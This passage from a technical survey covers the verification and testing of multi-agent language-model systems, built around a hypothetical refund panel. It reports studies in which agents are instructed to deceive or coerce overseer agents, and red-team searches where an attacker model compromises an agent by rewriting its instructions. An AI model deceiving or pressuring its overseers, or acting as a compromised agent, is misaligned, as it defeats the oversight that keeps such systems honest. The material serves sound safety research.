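If the members of the group see different things and remember everything they have seen, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Their growing memories can encode the run of any computer program, so such an algorithm could also predict whether any program will ever stop, which is impossible. Language models can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that remembers only what fits in its prompt has a finite number of possible memories. The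 problem is then decidable in principle, but there are far too many possible memories to search.

Even for agents that remember nothing beyond the current state, exact checking is intractable for many real systems. Kurpiewski (2025), in *E-voting, Card Games, and Drone Teams*, instead computes a lower and an upper bound on the answer. The group has the ability if the lower bound is "yes" and lacks the ability if the upper bound is "no". Otherwise, the question stays open. Kurpiewski tried these methods on bridge hands, drone teams and voting systems, including models in which a coercer pressures voters. In many cases, the methods gave answers for models with millions of states that exact checking could not handle.

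### Any number of agents

Parameterised verification tries to determine whether a property holds for every number of agents, which no series of searches at fixed sizes can do. The engineer writes one template that all the agents follow and asks whether the property holds for *n* copies of it, for every *n* above some minimum. This problem is also undecidable in general, because agents can act as a computer's memory, which grows as more agents are added. Researchers therefore look for restricted kinds of system for which the problem is decidable.

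Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2016), in *Formal Verification of Opinion Formation in Swarms*, found one for robots that follow a majority rule. In the simplest version of the rule, three robots picked at random form a team, and all three adopt the opinion that most of them hold. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's template also gives each opinion a quality, and it lets a robot stop listening for a while after it adopts an opinion. One property they check is

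AF ⋁ₒ AG *p*(*o*),

where *p*(*o*) means that every robot holds opinion *o*. In words, whatever happens, the swarm eventually agrees on some opinion and never changes it afterwards. A stronger property requires that the swarm settle on the best opinion. They also ask whether every robot knows that agreement will come.

Their solution replaces numbers of robots with proportions. If a fraction *p* of a very large swarm favours an opinion, the chance that most members of a random team of three favour it is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If every robot updates in each round, an initial share of 60 per cent is expected to rise to about 65, 72, 80 and then 90 per cent. These figures are practically the same for ten thousand robots as for a million, so one finite model can represent all large swarms. Kouvaros and Lomuscio built this method into a toolkit and used it to verify majority-rule protocols in swarms of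 any large size.

The method requires each agent to hear from only a few others in a very large group. The refund panel does not meet this condition. If three of five agents favour approval, a random team of three has a majority for it with probability 0.7, while the formula for large swarms gives 0.648. The method also follows the swarm's average behaviour, so it leaves out runs in which chance favours the minority. The template assumes that every agent follows the rule. The survey of robotic systems describes another method by Kouvaros and Lomuscio that models faults and considers the ratio of faulty to working robots.

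The short proofs in earlier sections already cover the median and trimming rules for panels of any size. Parameterised checking is more useful when a rule is too complicated for a proof by hand.

### What an agent decides and what then happens

Dennis and colleagues study satellites, rescue robots and cruise control for cars. In these systems, a "rational agent" makes the high-level choices and a separate control system carries them out. The agent's program keeps explicit lists of its beliefs, goals and plans. They argue that the crucial thing to verify is that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. In their notation, this means replacing

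□¬bad with □**B**¬bad,

where **B** stands for "the agent believes". The first formula requires that nothing bad ever happens, while the second only requires that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening.

To check the second formula, an engineer works out from the program what information can reach the agent, and a model checker then tries every combination of that information. The engineer can afterwards add separate assumptions about the real world and derive further results from them. With several agents, the engineer can check them one at a time and combine the results by deduction, which avoids searching all their joint states.

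On the refund panel, the property might be that agent B never approves a refund unless it believes a receipt exists. If agent A convinces B that a nonexistent receipt exists, B can approve the refund without violating the property, and the shop loses money. The check covers only what B does given its beliefs, so it doesn't detect A's influence on those beliefs.

Dennis and colleagues chose this restriction because a model of the whole world contains many assumptions, which can be buried so deeply that neither users nor modellers notice them. Leaving the world out makes these assumptions explicit. If the owner adds the assumption that every receipt B believes in exists, it follows that B never approves a refund without a receipt. Anyone who doubts the conclusion then knows which assumption to examine.

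The method is harder to apply to a language model, which has no list of beliefs for the checker to read. The owner can partly solve this problem by having each language model fill in a form, with entries such as "receipt found: yes" and a document number, and having ordinary code make the decision based on the form. A model checker can verify that code completely, but it can't establish that the entries in the form are true.

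### Repairing a protocol from its counterexamples

An engineer who uses a counterexample to improve the system is doing design as well as verification. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) automated this for the protocols that agents use to coordinate. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads a description of a task and lists the agents, the message channels and the locks that stop two agents from using the same resource at once. It then writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, a notation for concurrent programs. If an agent must make a judgement, such as whether to approve a document, the protocol includes both outcomes. The model checker TLC then tries every outcome in every possible order of events.

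TLC checks for deadlocks, for two agents holding the same lock, and for locks or messages left over at the end. If it finds a violation, the language model receives the counterexample and edits the steps. In one common fault, an agent's tool fails, so the agent tries again and sends an extra message. Nobody reads that message, because the coordinating agent stops once it has received the number of messages it expected. A tester could easily miss this fault, because it happens only when a tool fails at the wrong moment.

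Xia and colleagues tried the method on 48 tasks with three to seven agents. Thirty protocols passed the first check, and the rest passed after one to four repairs. Only four of the protocols for the 16 hardest tasks passed the first check. Deadlocks prompted 20 of the 29 repairs. The largest protocol had 7.7 million states, and every search finished within a minute.

They then had language models carry out the tasks in four arrangements. The table gives the results for gpt-5-mini, a small model, with 432 runs per arrangement.

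| Arrangement | What the software enforces | Runs that met every objective | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol in the prompts, with a monitor | Allowed channels, message types and locks, but not the order of steps | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Verified protocol in the prompts, no such monitor | Only that each tool exists | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Verified protocol run by a mediator program | All use of locks and channels | 44.7% | 4.5% |
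| Shared chat room | No coordination rules | 29.3% | 32.6% |

TLC doesn't check for livelock, in which agents keep acting without making progress. It had ruled out deadlock in every verified protocol, but deadlocks still occurred in the monitored runs. The language models sometimes took steps in the wrong order, and the monitor didn't stop them. The mediator program was stricter, but it couldn't adapt when a tool failed, so fewer than half of its runs met every objective.

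A separate test gives better evidence that the model checking itself helped. Across 15 tasks and 270 runs, Xia and colleagues used the same monitor throughout and compared protocols that had passed the check with versions that had not. The share of runs with deadlock or livelock fell from 31.1 to 14.1 per cent, and the average share of objectives met rose from 72.6 to 82.1 per cent.

The repair loop can itself reduce how much of the agents' behaviour is checked. Five of the 29 repairs followed searches that ran out of time, and these repairs shortened the message queues or simplified how agents retry. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that such changes can remove behaviour the task was meant to include, even though the simplified protocol then passes.

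Like the protocols that are correct by construction, TraceFix leaves the content of messages unchecked, so it can't stop a compromised agent from sending false information through a permitted channel.

### Computing a strategy within a safety bound

A solver can also work out the agent's strategy from a model and a safety requirement. *FormIDEAble* (Lestingi, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot that helps to evacuate a building. When the robot finds someone who has fallen, it can ask a nearby survivor to help or call a professional rescuer, but survivors may refuse and rescuers are scarce. The paper draws on social identity psychology, which holds that people are more willing to help those they see as part of their own group. A predictor estimates from visible cues how likely a survivor is to feel this way.

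The solver looks for the strategy σ that solves

minimise E_σ[cost] subject to P_σ(◊*G* ∧ cost ≤ *B*) ≥ *p*.

Here *G* is the safety goal, such as the person receiving help, *B* is a limit on time or another resource, and *p* is the required probability. The solver finds the strategy that uses the least time or other resource among those that reach the goal within the limit with probability at least *p*.

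The results depend heavily on the goal the designer specifies. In one experiment, the robot had one survivor available and two people to rescue, one of them a child. Strategies that only had to complete the task were faster than random choices, but they didn't consistently improve the child's chances. When Lestingi and colleagues added priority for the child to the goal, the child's chances rose substantially, but the rescue took slightly longer.

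They also tested the strategies in 4,000 runs of a separate evacuation simulator. With 800 people and nine rescuers, evacuation was faster than when the robot always asked survivors. It was about as fast as when the robot always called rescuers, but the robot made fewer calls. Computing a strategy took about 2.25 seconds on average for the largest cases.

The safety bound holds only under the model's assumptions, and the simulator gives some idea of how well those assumptions hold outside the model. Across a varied set of evacuations with the tighter of two time limits, about 93 per cent of the cases that the model predicted would be safe were safe, and in the rest help came too late. Real crowds would probably be harder to predict, because the predictor learned from 100 runs of the same simulator.

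Software can also lose the guarantee when it carries out the strategy. Suppose the refund panel alone is right on 97 per cent of requests at almost no cost, while a human reviewer is right on 99.9 per cent at £4 each. The cheapest way to be right on 98 per cent is to send about 35 per cent of requests, picked at random, to the reviewer. FormIDEAble's software always takes the action to which the strategy gives the highest probability. Here it would never use the reviewer, so only 97 per cent of decisions would be right. This problem does not arise if the strategy never chooses between actions at random, or if the software picks each action with the probability the strategy gives it.

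### Proofs about compiled code

Until recently, proofs about real programs were too expensive for most software. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify 8,700 lines of code. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models would change this, because a proof assistant rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. The model's mistakes then waste computing time but can't lead anyone to accept an invalid proof.

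In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote the proofs in a project with the verification company Theorem. They total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

The project started from the small fuzzing programs that come with many open-source libraries. Fuzzing means feeding a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash. As *Pre-QED* (2026) explains, Anthropic and Theorem compiled each library and its fuzzing program into a single file of machine instructions for RISC-V, a type of processor. Their software combined this file with a mathematical description of the processor and of how Linux runs programs to generate a specification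 that the program never crashes. Claude then wrote a proof, and the proof assistant Rocq checked it. Unlike fuzzing, the proof covers every input up to a size limit, which OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts at 64 megabytes.

The project covered 239 of these test programs and found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. One was in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. If a customer could upload an invoice that used such a bug to overwrite the memory of the program reading it, they might take control of the refund panel's software, and the rules about scores and messages would no longer protect the shop. The design guarantees assume that agents can affect one another only through the channels in the design, and proofs about ordinary code therefore support that assumption.

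AI can also find faults in software built for agents. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, recount how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a Claude model use formal languages to describe the company's toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions, which are errors that depend on the order of events. Tolmach and Klaus welcome the result but point out that finding bugs doesn't prove the remaining code correct.

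The proofs about the 123 libraries are also limited, because each covers only the way a particular test program uses the library. If the test program opens one file, reads it and closes it, the proof doesn't cover a program that reads two files at once. *Pre-QED* shows that such proofs can hold while the library still has bugs. A proof about RISC-V code also doesn't cover the version of the library that runs on the x86 processors common in servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program for x86. The proof is about the machine code itself, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

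A program that has been proved never to crash can still give wrong answers. If a programmer used the mean instead of the median by mistake, scores of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 1 would give 0.52 and the shop would pay. To rule out this mistake, the owner needs a proof that the program meets a specification of the right answer. The specification is easy to write for a median of five: the result is one of the scores, at least three scores are no higher than it, and at least three are no lower. According to OpenNET, Claude has also produced a proof of this stronger kind, showing that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, follows the published standard.

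### The language model inside the verified program

The software that runs a language model is ordinary code too, so a proof could show that it never crashes and does its arithmetic correctly. Even then, agent B could give in to flattery, because its answers depend on billions of numbers that the model learned in training, and nobody wrote those numbers to meet a specification.

B has too many possible inputs to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages of 100 items. The libraries also accept too many inputs to check individually, but their code follows rules that programmers wrote, and a proof can use those rules to cover all the inputs together. Nobody has written down rules for a language model's judgement that a proof could use in this way.

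Treating each language model as free to give any output avoids the problem for some properties. For example, the trimming rule protects the panel from one compromised agent however that agent behaves. But this approach can't establish that the shop never pays a fraudulent claim, because the model checker finds a run in which all five agents approve one. The engineer can remove that run from the model only by assuming that most of the agents judge the claim correctly, and then has to run experiments with the actual language models to find out how often they do.

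## Testing how real agents influence one another

Experiments with the refund panel's language models have to measure how far one agent's message changes another's judgement, because a diagram of the connections shows only which messages each agent receives. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* distinguishes this visible exposure from realised influence, which is how much a source shapes another agent's beliefs.

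### Changing one message and nothing else

A tester runs the panel on a request up to the point where agent A speaks, then continues the run twice. In one continuation A sends a neutral message, and in the other it urges approval. Both continuations start from the same state, including the agents' memories.

Suppose the tester does this for 200 requests and records agent B's decisions. B approves 70 requests in both continuations and 90 in neither. It approves 30 only after A's urging and 10 only after the neutral message. The urging has raised B's approval rate from 40 to 50 per cent. With *n* pairs, of which *b* changed in the direction A wanted and *c* in the other direction,

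effect = (*b* − *c*)/*n* = 0.10, with standard error √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n* ≈ 0.031.

The 95 per cent interval runs from 4 to 16 percentage points, about two standard errors either side of the estimate. If the tester had used one set of 200 requests for the neutral message and a different set for the urging, the same approval rates would have given an interval from just above 0 to almost 20 points. Pairing the requests removes the noise from some being easier to approve than others.

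Checking a promised limit of two percentage points on the effect of rewording takes many more pairs. If B's two decisions differ in a fifth of the pairs, as they do here, the tester needs about 1,900 pairs to reduce the margin of error to two points. The ten requests that B approved only after the neutral message could be due to chance, or B could distrust agents that push. Repeating both continuations several times for each request would help to tell these explanations apart.

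In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, Wang (2026) used this kind of design to test nine language models as auditors' assistants. Each model read a file in which a client's figure for an account was lower than the audit team expected. The client gave two reasons for the gap, but the documents supported only one, so the evidence pointed to an estimate between the two figures. The model gave its estimate and then received a message that called it too high or too low, with no new evidence. The message came from the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of equal rank or the client's finance chief. A control message only asked the model to confirm or revise its estimate.

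Wang collected 48 first answers from each model and continued each answer separately with 15 different messages, which gave 6,480 second answers. Wang analysed only the 371 of 432 first answers that matched the evidence. The table shows how often the models then moved their estimates more than a tenth of the gap in the requested direction.

| Who asked, and for what | Six GPT-6 and Claude models | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.8 27B |
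|---|---|---|---|
| Partner, lower | 2% | 100% | 90% |
| Colleague, lower | 1% | 11% | 35% |
| Client, lower | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Partner, higher | 25% | 100% | 92% |
| Colleague, higher | 19% | 100% | 50% |
| Client, higher | 4% | 92% | 4% |

The six GPT-6 and Claude models also raised their estimates in 4 per cent of the control trials, so the client had practically no effect on them. The ninth model, Granite 4.2 30B, gave only 16 usable first answers, too few to conclude much from.

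An agent that averages opinions with fixed weights gives its partner's opinion the same weight whether the partner asks for a higher or a lower estimate. Qwen's answers seem to roughly fit this pattern. The GPT-6 and Claude models responded mostly when the partner asked for a higher estimate, which is the cautious direction in an audit. Individual models also differed widely, which the combined figures don't show. When the partner asked for a higher estimate, Claude Opus 5.5 gave way in 2 per cent of trials and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 50 per cent.

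Wang's other messages show why the control matters. Some added a hint that the human auditor might get a promotion or a job with the client. To control for length, Wang compared these with messages that instead added a similarly long sentence about a meeting room or an office move. The models gave way in 52 of 1,484 trials with the hint and in 194 of 1,484 with the irrelevant sentence. When the client hinted at a job, most models reported the matter to someone more senior instead of giving way. All these messages were mild and were presented as coming from people, so the rates may not carry over to a refund agent that receives messages from another program.

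### What clean trials can support

Suppose the tester picks 300 requests at random from the shop's ordinary traffic, runs them with one compromised agent and finds no wrongful payment. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the trials leave standing at 95 per cent confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

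The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 300 clean trials the limit is 1 per cent. If the shop handles 2,000 requests a day, that result is compatible with 20 wrongful payments a day. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent. A limit of one in a million would require about 3 million clean trials, more than four years of the shop's requests.

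The trials also have to be independent. If the tester runs 30 requests ten times each, the repeats show how random the agents are but add no new kinds of request. The panel might always fail on some type of request, and testing 30 different requests can at best show that this type makes up no more than about 10 per cent of requests.

The calculation doesn't apply to an attacker, whose requests don't come from the ordinary traffic. If one message in a thousand always got a fraudulent refund paid, 300 random trials would miss it 74 per cent of the time, but an attacker who found it could send it every time. An attacker can also succeed through persistence alone. At a true rate of 1 per cent, 100 independent attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

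The calculation also applies only to the group the tester tried. With seven models to choose from and five seats, the owner could form 462 different panels, even if the order of the seats doesn't matter. Testing each panel 300 times would take 138,600 trials. The owner could avoid most of this work if the behaviour of a group followed from tests of its members, but recent experiments suggest that it doesn't.

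### Influence depends on who is talking to whom

In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026), Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues tested pairs drawn from seven open-weight models on sarcasm, sentiment and common-sense questions, using a pool of 238,682 texts. Both models first answered alone, ten times for each text. One model then saw an opposing answer from the other, with a short explanation, and answered another ten times. The influence score is the average rise in the probability that this model gives the other's answer. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model always switches.

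Most scores were above 0.5, and they varied more with the model that received the message than with the one that sent it. A model that was stable in isolation could still be influenced. When tested alone, Google's Gemma 27B gave the same answer all ten times for 99.95 per cent of the sarcasm texts, so a tester would have found nothing wrong, but its average score on that task was 0.89.

The mix of models also affected how easily agents were influenced. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B was 17 to 79 per cent less easily influenced by other models than by a copy of itself, depending on the task. Meta's Llama 70B was 13 to 27 per cent more easily influenced by other models. Results from a panel of five copies of one model would therefore be a poor guide to how a mixed panel behaves.

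Some messages backfired and made the receiver more attached to its own answer, in about 15 per cent of exchanges on sarcasm, 12 per cent on common-sense questions and 7 per cent on sentiment. Averaging with non-negative weights cannot produce this effect. Removing the receiver's own first answer from its prompt raised Llama 70B's influence on Qwen 72B from 0.13 to 0.76. When Llama was the receiver, its score stayed at 0.53. Qwen's attachment to its first answer therefore seems to depend on having that answer in its prompt.

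These scores don't predict how often a deployed agent would change its mind, because Laustsen and colleagues gave each kind of disagreement equal weight, however rare it was. They also used compressed versions of fairly small models and only one exchange per pair.

Larger models had no consistent advantage in those single exchanges between different models, but they did in a longer game. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 24 agents choose among three meaningless labels. At each step, a random agent sent a label to another, which remembered the last 20 labels it had received. The agents were split equally among a large, a medium and a small model from the same family, and each group started with its memories filled with a different label. In all seven families tested, with 108 trials each, the most capable model's label won most often. With two labels and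 two models, the larger model's label won between 67 and 83 per cent of trials in the four families tested. There was no clear winner among three models of similar size from different families.

Minegishi and colleagues explain this by a tendency to say the most common label in memory more often than its share. If *x*ₖ is the share of statements that use label *k*, and *w*ₖ is the strength of this tendency in the model that started with it, their equation is

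d*x*ₖ/dτ = *x*ₖ(*w*ₖ*x*ₖ − Σₗ *w*ₗ*x*ₗ²),

where one unit of τ is the time it takes to replace a whole memory. They estimate *w* at 3.44 for the largest Gemma 4 model they used and 2.52 for the smallest. If those two models' labels start level at 0.5, the larger model's label gains at a rate of 0.5 × (1.72 − 1.49), or about 0.12 per unit of time, and the gain speeds up as its share grows. If agents simply repeated labels in proportion to their memories, as plain averaging would have it, the expected shares would stay at 0.5.

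The equation describes the behaviour only roughly, since its predictions for Gemma 4 had a correlation of 0.65 with the measured changes. But a refund panel that behaved this way would tend to turn a narrow majority into a unanimous vote, whichever side had the better evidence. The game had no evidence or arguments, which may be why model size mattered more there than in Laustsen and colleagues' tests. An owner can't safely use model size to predict which agents will influence which others.

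### Agents that try to influence each other

The agents in those experiments had no instruction to persuade anyone. Smith and colleagues gave one agent that instruction in five settings. In three of them, it sought an overseer agent's approval for a data-protection proposal, a piece of code or a research report that the overseer had grounds to reject. In the other two, two agents negotiated a meeting time or shared a research project. For the first four settings, the researchers paired six influencing models with three target models and ran each condition 100 times per pair and scenario, which produced more than 52,000 usable transcripts.

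| Instruction to the influencing agent | Rise in the overseer's approval rate | Meetings at the agent's preferred time | Negotiations that ended without a meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 19 points | 36% | 35% |
| Deceive | 31 points | 70% | 13% |
| Coerce | 6 points | 54% | 45% |

Without any such instruction, the agent got its preferred time in only 3 per cent of negotiations. In the research setting, which tested only persuasion, the instruction raised by 21 percentage points the share of runs in which the other agent changed direction. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 faced a copy of itself, the rise was over 62 points.

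The figure of 6 points for coercion includes runs in which the agent refused to coerce, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 95 per cent of the time. It therefore understates the danger to the shop's owner from an attacker who picks a model that doesn't refuse. Among runs with a genuine attempt, the rise was 15 points, but this figure compares runs that differ in more than the coercion, because the agents' own choices determined which runs counted as attempts. A statistical correction for this selection reduced the effect to between 6 and 10 points.

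When overseers rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80 per cent of the time and usually said that it had no bearing on their decision. They were much worse at resisting deception, so a panel that passes a test with threats could still fail badly against false claims. The effect between the same pairs of models also ranged from 6 to 31 points depending on the sender's instruction, which is hard to reconcile with averaging models that give each sender one weight whatever it says.

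The averages across all pairs are fairly precise, but for one pair in one setting, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of at least roughly 13 to 25 points. A ten-point shift, five times the limit the owner had in mind, could therefore be reported as "no significant effect". Smith and colleagues also tested only two agents at a time, and they warn that measured capabilities don't transfer reliably to other partners or settings.

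### Whether the agents fit an averaging formula

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) reports that groups of language models closely fit the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which each agent mixes the group's average with its own first opinion. The fit held across several model families and tasks, both when every agent heard every other and when all messages went through a central agent. The paper cites an earlier finding that plain DeGroot averaging does not fit.

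*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that how well the Friedkin–Johnsen formula fits depends on the model. Five copies of one model exchanged short posts about a fictional person for 20 rounds, and software scored the tone of each post. The formula's total error was 0.11 for DeepSeek V3 and 1.65 for Mistral Large.

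For the refund panel, their estimates of the anchors matter more than the quality of the fit. On average, the agents gave their first opinions a weight of only 0.02 to 0.18, depending on the model. The limit of 1/6 on a compromised agent's total influence assumed an anchor of 0.5. An anchor of 0.18 would raise the limit to 0.48, and an anchor of 0.02 would raise it to 0.91. The theorem would still be true for such agents, but the owner would have promised a limit that was too low.

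Two things make the good fits in this experiment less convincing. The prompt told the agents to combine the others' messages with their own previous opinions, which is close to telling them to average. Also, once all the agents agree, every averaging formula predicts no further change, so a group that agrees early will fit well whatever its weights are.

A model can also match the overall trend but miss details that matter for a guarantee. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) found broadly similar trends in simulated political discussions and in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. But on nuclear energy, the language models jumped towards neutrality where the Friedkin–Johnsen model predicted a gradual change. In such a case, a limit on how far an agent's opinion moves in one round could fail even if the predicted final average was correct.

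Putting opinions into words can distort them. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) measured this distortion in four models. The Llama model shifted all opinions downwards, while the GPT models pushed them towards both extremes. In groups without anchors, lopsided distortions built up into a confident but wrong consensus. Anchored groups stayed much closer to the correct value, which favours anchoring. Distortion can also move a score outside the range of the initial scores, which neither formula allows.

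The weights may also change from one request to the next. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* keeps the Friedkin–Johnsen description but lets each agent's influence depend on the question. An owner who measured the weights on small refunds couldn't assume they hold for large ones, and would need a limit that covers the largest weight any request can produce.

Xing and colleagues test the formula with less information, using only a log of yes and no votes and an estimate of who influences whom. They check whether any Friedkin–Johnsen model within a chosen range could have produced the log. To do this, they divide the possible anchors and first opinions into a grid and use a solver to search for a combination that reproduces the votes.

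The grid introduces some error, so the method can't give a definite answer when the closest match is near the tester's threshold. Suppose the tester accepts mismatches in up to 10 per cent of the votes in each round, and the grid's error is 5 per cent. If no combination on the grid comes within 15 per cent of the log, no model in the range comes within 10 per cent. If some combination comes within 5 per cent, some model in the range comes within 10 per cent. If the closest combination is between 5 and 15 per cent from the log, the test is inconclusive.

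A failed test would show that the owner's formula is wrong for these agents, but passing is much weaker evidence that it is right, because very different models can produce the same votes. Suppose B starts at 0.4 and votes no, the average of the five scores is 0.7, and B then votes yes. B's new score would be 0.67 with an anchor of 0.1 and 0.52 with an anchor of 0.6, so both anchors fit the log. If all the honest agents had B's anchor, an agent that never changes its score would have a total influence of 0.64 with the weaker anchor and 0.12 with the stronger one. Xing and colleagues found that several combinations produced identical votes in an example with ten agents.

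Their proof also assumes that few opinions are close to the voting threshold. With a grid error of 5 per cent, at most 2.5 per cent of the agents may be within about 0.32 of it. On a panel of five, no agent may be that close, which rules out ordinary scores such as 0.3 and 0.4. The method looks better suited to large, sharply divided groups. Xing and colleagues tried it only on votes they had generated from Friedkin–Johnsen models, so they have shown that the test works as intended but not whether language models would pass it.

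### When small changes of set-up change the result

Most tests of a multi-agent system are partly simulated, because the tester has to invent the customers, the attacker or the other agents. Such a test can help validate an assumption only if the result doesn't depend on arbitrary details of the simulation.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested how prompt format affects cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two copies of a model played ten rounds, and the prompt described each as a strategic player trying to maximise its own payoff. Changing that description from a plain paragraph to a descriptive bullet list cut GPT-5.2's cooperation rate from 98 to 23 per cent. With 30 runs of each version, the 95 per cent interval for the drop was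 62 to 88 percentage points. The largest difference between any two formats was 78 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Interaction made most of these effects larger. The same change of format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by an average of 27 points against opponents that followed fixed rules, compared with 75 against a copy of itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also became more sensitive, but DeepSeek-V3.2 became less so. A tester who varies one refund agent's prompt while scripting the others' messages could therefore badly misjudge how much the wording matters to the whole panel.

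In an earlier paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers argue that a claim should be no stronger than the audit behind it. An audit means varying the choices in the simulation and reporting which results hold. They would require the least auditing for a simulation that only suggests an idea, more for one meant to explain a mechanism, and the most for one that guides policy. They also point out that realism does not guarantee robustness, because a lifelike simulation can still give a different answer when someone reformats a prompt.

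The shop's panel will run with one exact prompt, so its behaviour under other prompts can reasonably be ignored for the parts the owner can freeze. Real customers and attackers, however, will phrase things in their own ways, so the simulated ones need to be varied. The owner could repeat the 300 trials under, say, four versions of the simulation that ought to be equivalent. If all 1,200 trials are clean, the limit for an even mixture of the four versions falls to 0.25 per cent, but the limit for each version alone is still 1 per cent. If the versions disagree, the owner should report the worst one.

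For the trimming rule, such an audit is important for checking what the theorem takes as given, especially the agents' first scores. The guarantee itself needs no audit, because the theorem holds whatever the prompt format.

### A design chosen by attacking it

Attack tests can also guide the design itself. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *MaMa*, set two language models against each other. One proposes a system, including its agents, their tools and who may talk to whom. The other chooses an agent to compromise, rewrites its instructions and sees how much harm results. It makes 25 attempts and learns from its most successful ones. The designer then sees the five strongest attacks and revises the system, and the cycle repeats. The aim is to find the design *a* that maximises

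quality(*a*) + η · min safety(*a*′),

where *a*′ ranges over every version of *a* with the permitted number of compromised agents, and η sets how much safety counts.

Another language model rated safety from 1 to 5, with 5 being the safest. Its ratings agreed well with human ratings of 50 sample runs. The starting designs already had common protections, such as limits on which tools each agent could use. The table shows average ratings for the five least safe runs or strongest attacks.

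| Task | Starting design, no attack | Starting design, one compromised agent | MaMa's design, one compromised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Writing code | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

The improvement largely persisted when the attacker or the agents used other language models. Most of the designs stayed fairly safe with up to three compromised agents, but safety often dropped steeply beyond that. A separate test used fixed rules to check whether the attacker had brought about a specified harmful action. The attacker's success rate fell from 56 to 17 per cent in travel planning and from 47 to 25 per cent in writing code.

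Nöther and colleagues aim for systems that are "robust by construction". Their formula takes the minimum safety over every possible attack, but the search tries only 25 at a time. If it misses the worst attack, the measured safety will be above the true minimum, perhaps well above it. Even if 25 independent attempts had all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 11 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The actual attempts weren't independent, since each one built on earlier ones. An average over five attacks can also look safe despite a serious failure, because four harmless attempts rated 5 and one disaster rated 1 average 4.2.

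The results give good evidence that MaMa's designs are safer than the starting ones against this kind of attacker, which helps an owner choose between designs. They don't guarantee safety against an attacker with more time or other powers, such as altering the tools or the connections between agents, which the attacker in the formula can't do. When Nöther and colleagues let an attacker tamper with what the tools returned, MaMa's design for writing code did no better than simpler defences.

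Designing for more attackers can also reduce quality. When the designer prepared for three compromised agents instead of one, the personal assistant's quality rating fell from 3.4 to 1.5.

On the refund panel, the search would be more useful for testing forged receipts and misleading selections of genuine documents, since these can change the honest agents' first scores and no theorem limits by how much. It would add little on the exchange of scores, where the trimming theorem already covers every attack by one compromised agent.

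## Monitoring after deployment and checking again after changes

Tests can miss the request that leads to the first bad payment, and a proof covers only the system and assumptions it was based on. Once the refund panel is running, the shop's owner can add a runtime monitor, a program that watches the system and blocks or reports forbidden steps. The monitor doesn't have to predict what the agents will do, because it acts only when an agent attempts a step.

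Suppose the panel's software asks to refund £80. The monitor then works through five steps:

1. It intercepts the request. The payment service takes orders only from the monitor, so the panel has no other way to pay.
2. It looks up its record of the case, which holds the agents' scores, the messages each has sent and the total the shop has refunded that day.
3. It compares the payment with the policy. For example, at least three final scores must exceed 0.5, the customer must have paid at least £80 and the day's refunds must stay below £5,000.
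4. It passes the payment on if every condition holds. Otherwise it blocks the payment and alerts a member of staff.
5. It updates the record, so that the next request starts from the new total.

Messages can go through the same steps. If the policy allows each agent one message per request, the monitor drops a second message from agent A. The monitor doesn't work if an agent can alter it, so it has to run separately from the agents. NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, a system for running agents in isolation, enforces its rules outside the agent's process, where the model's output can't change them.

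### What a monitor can enforce

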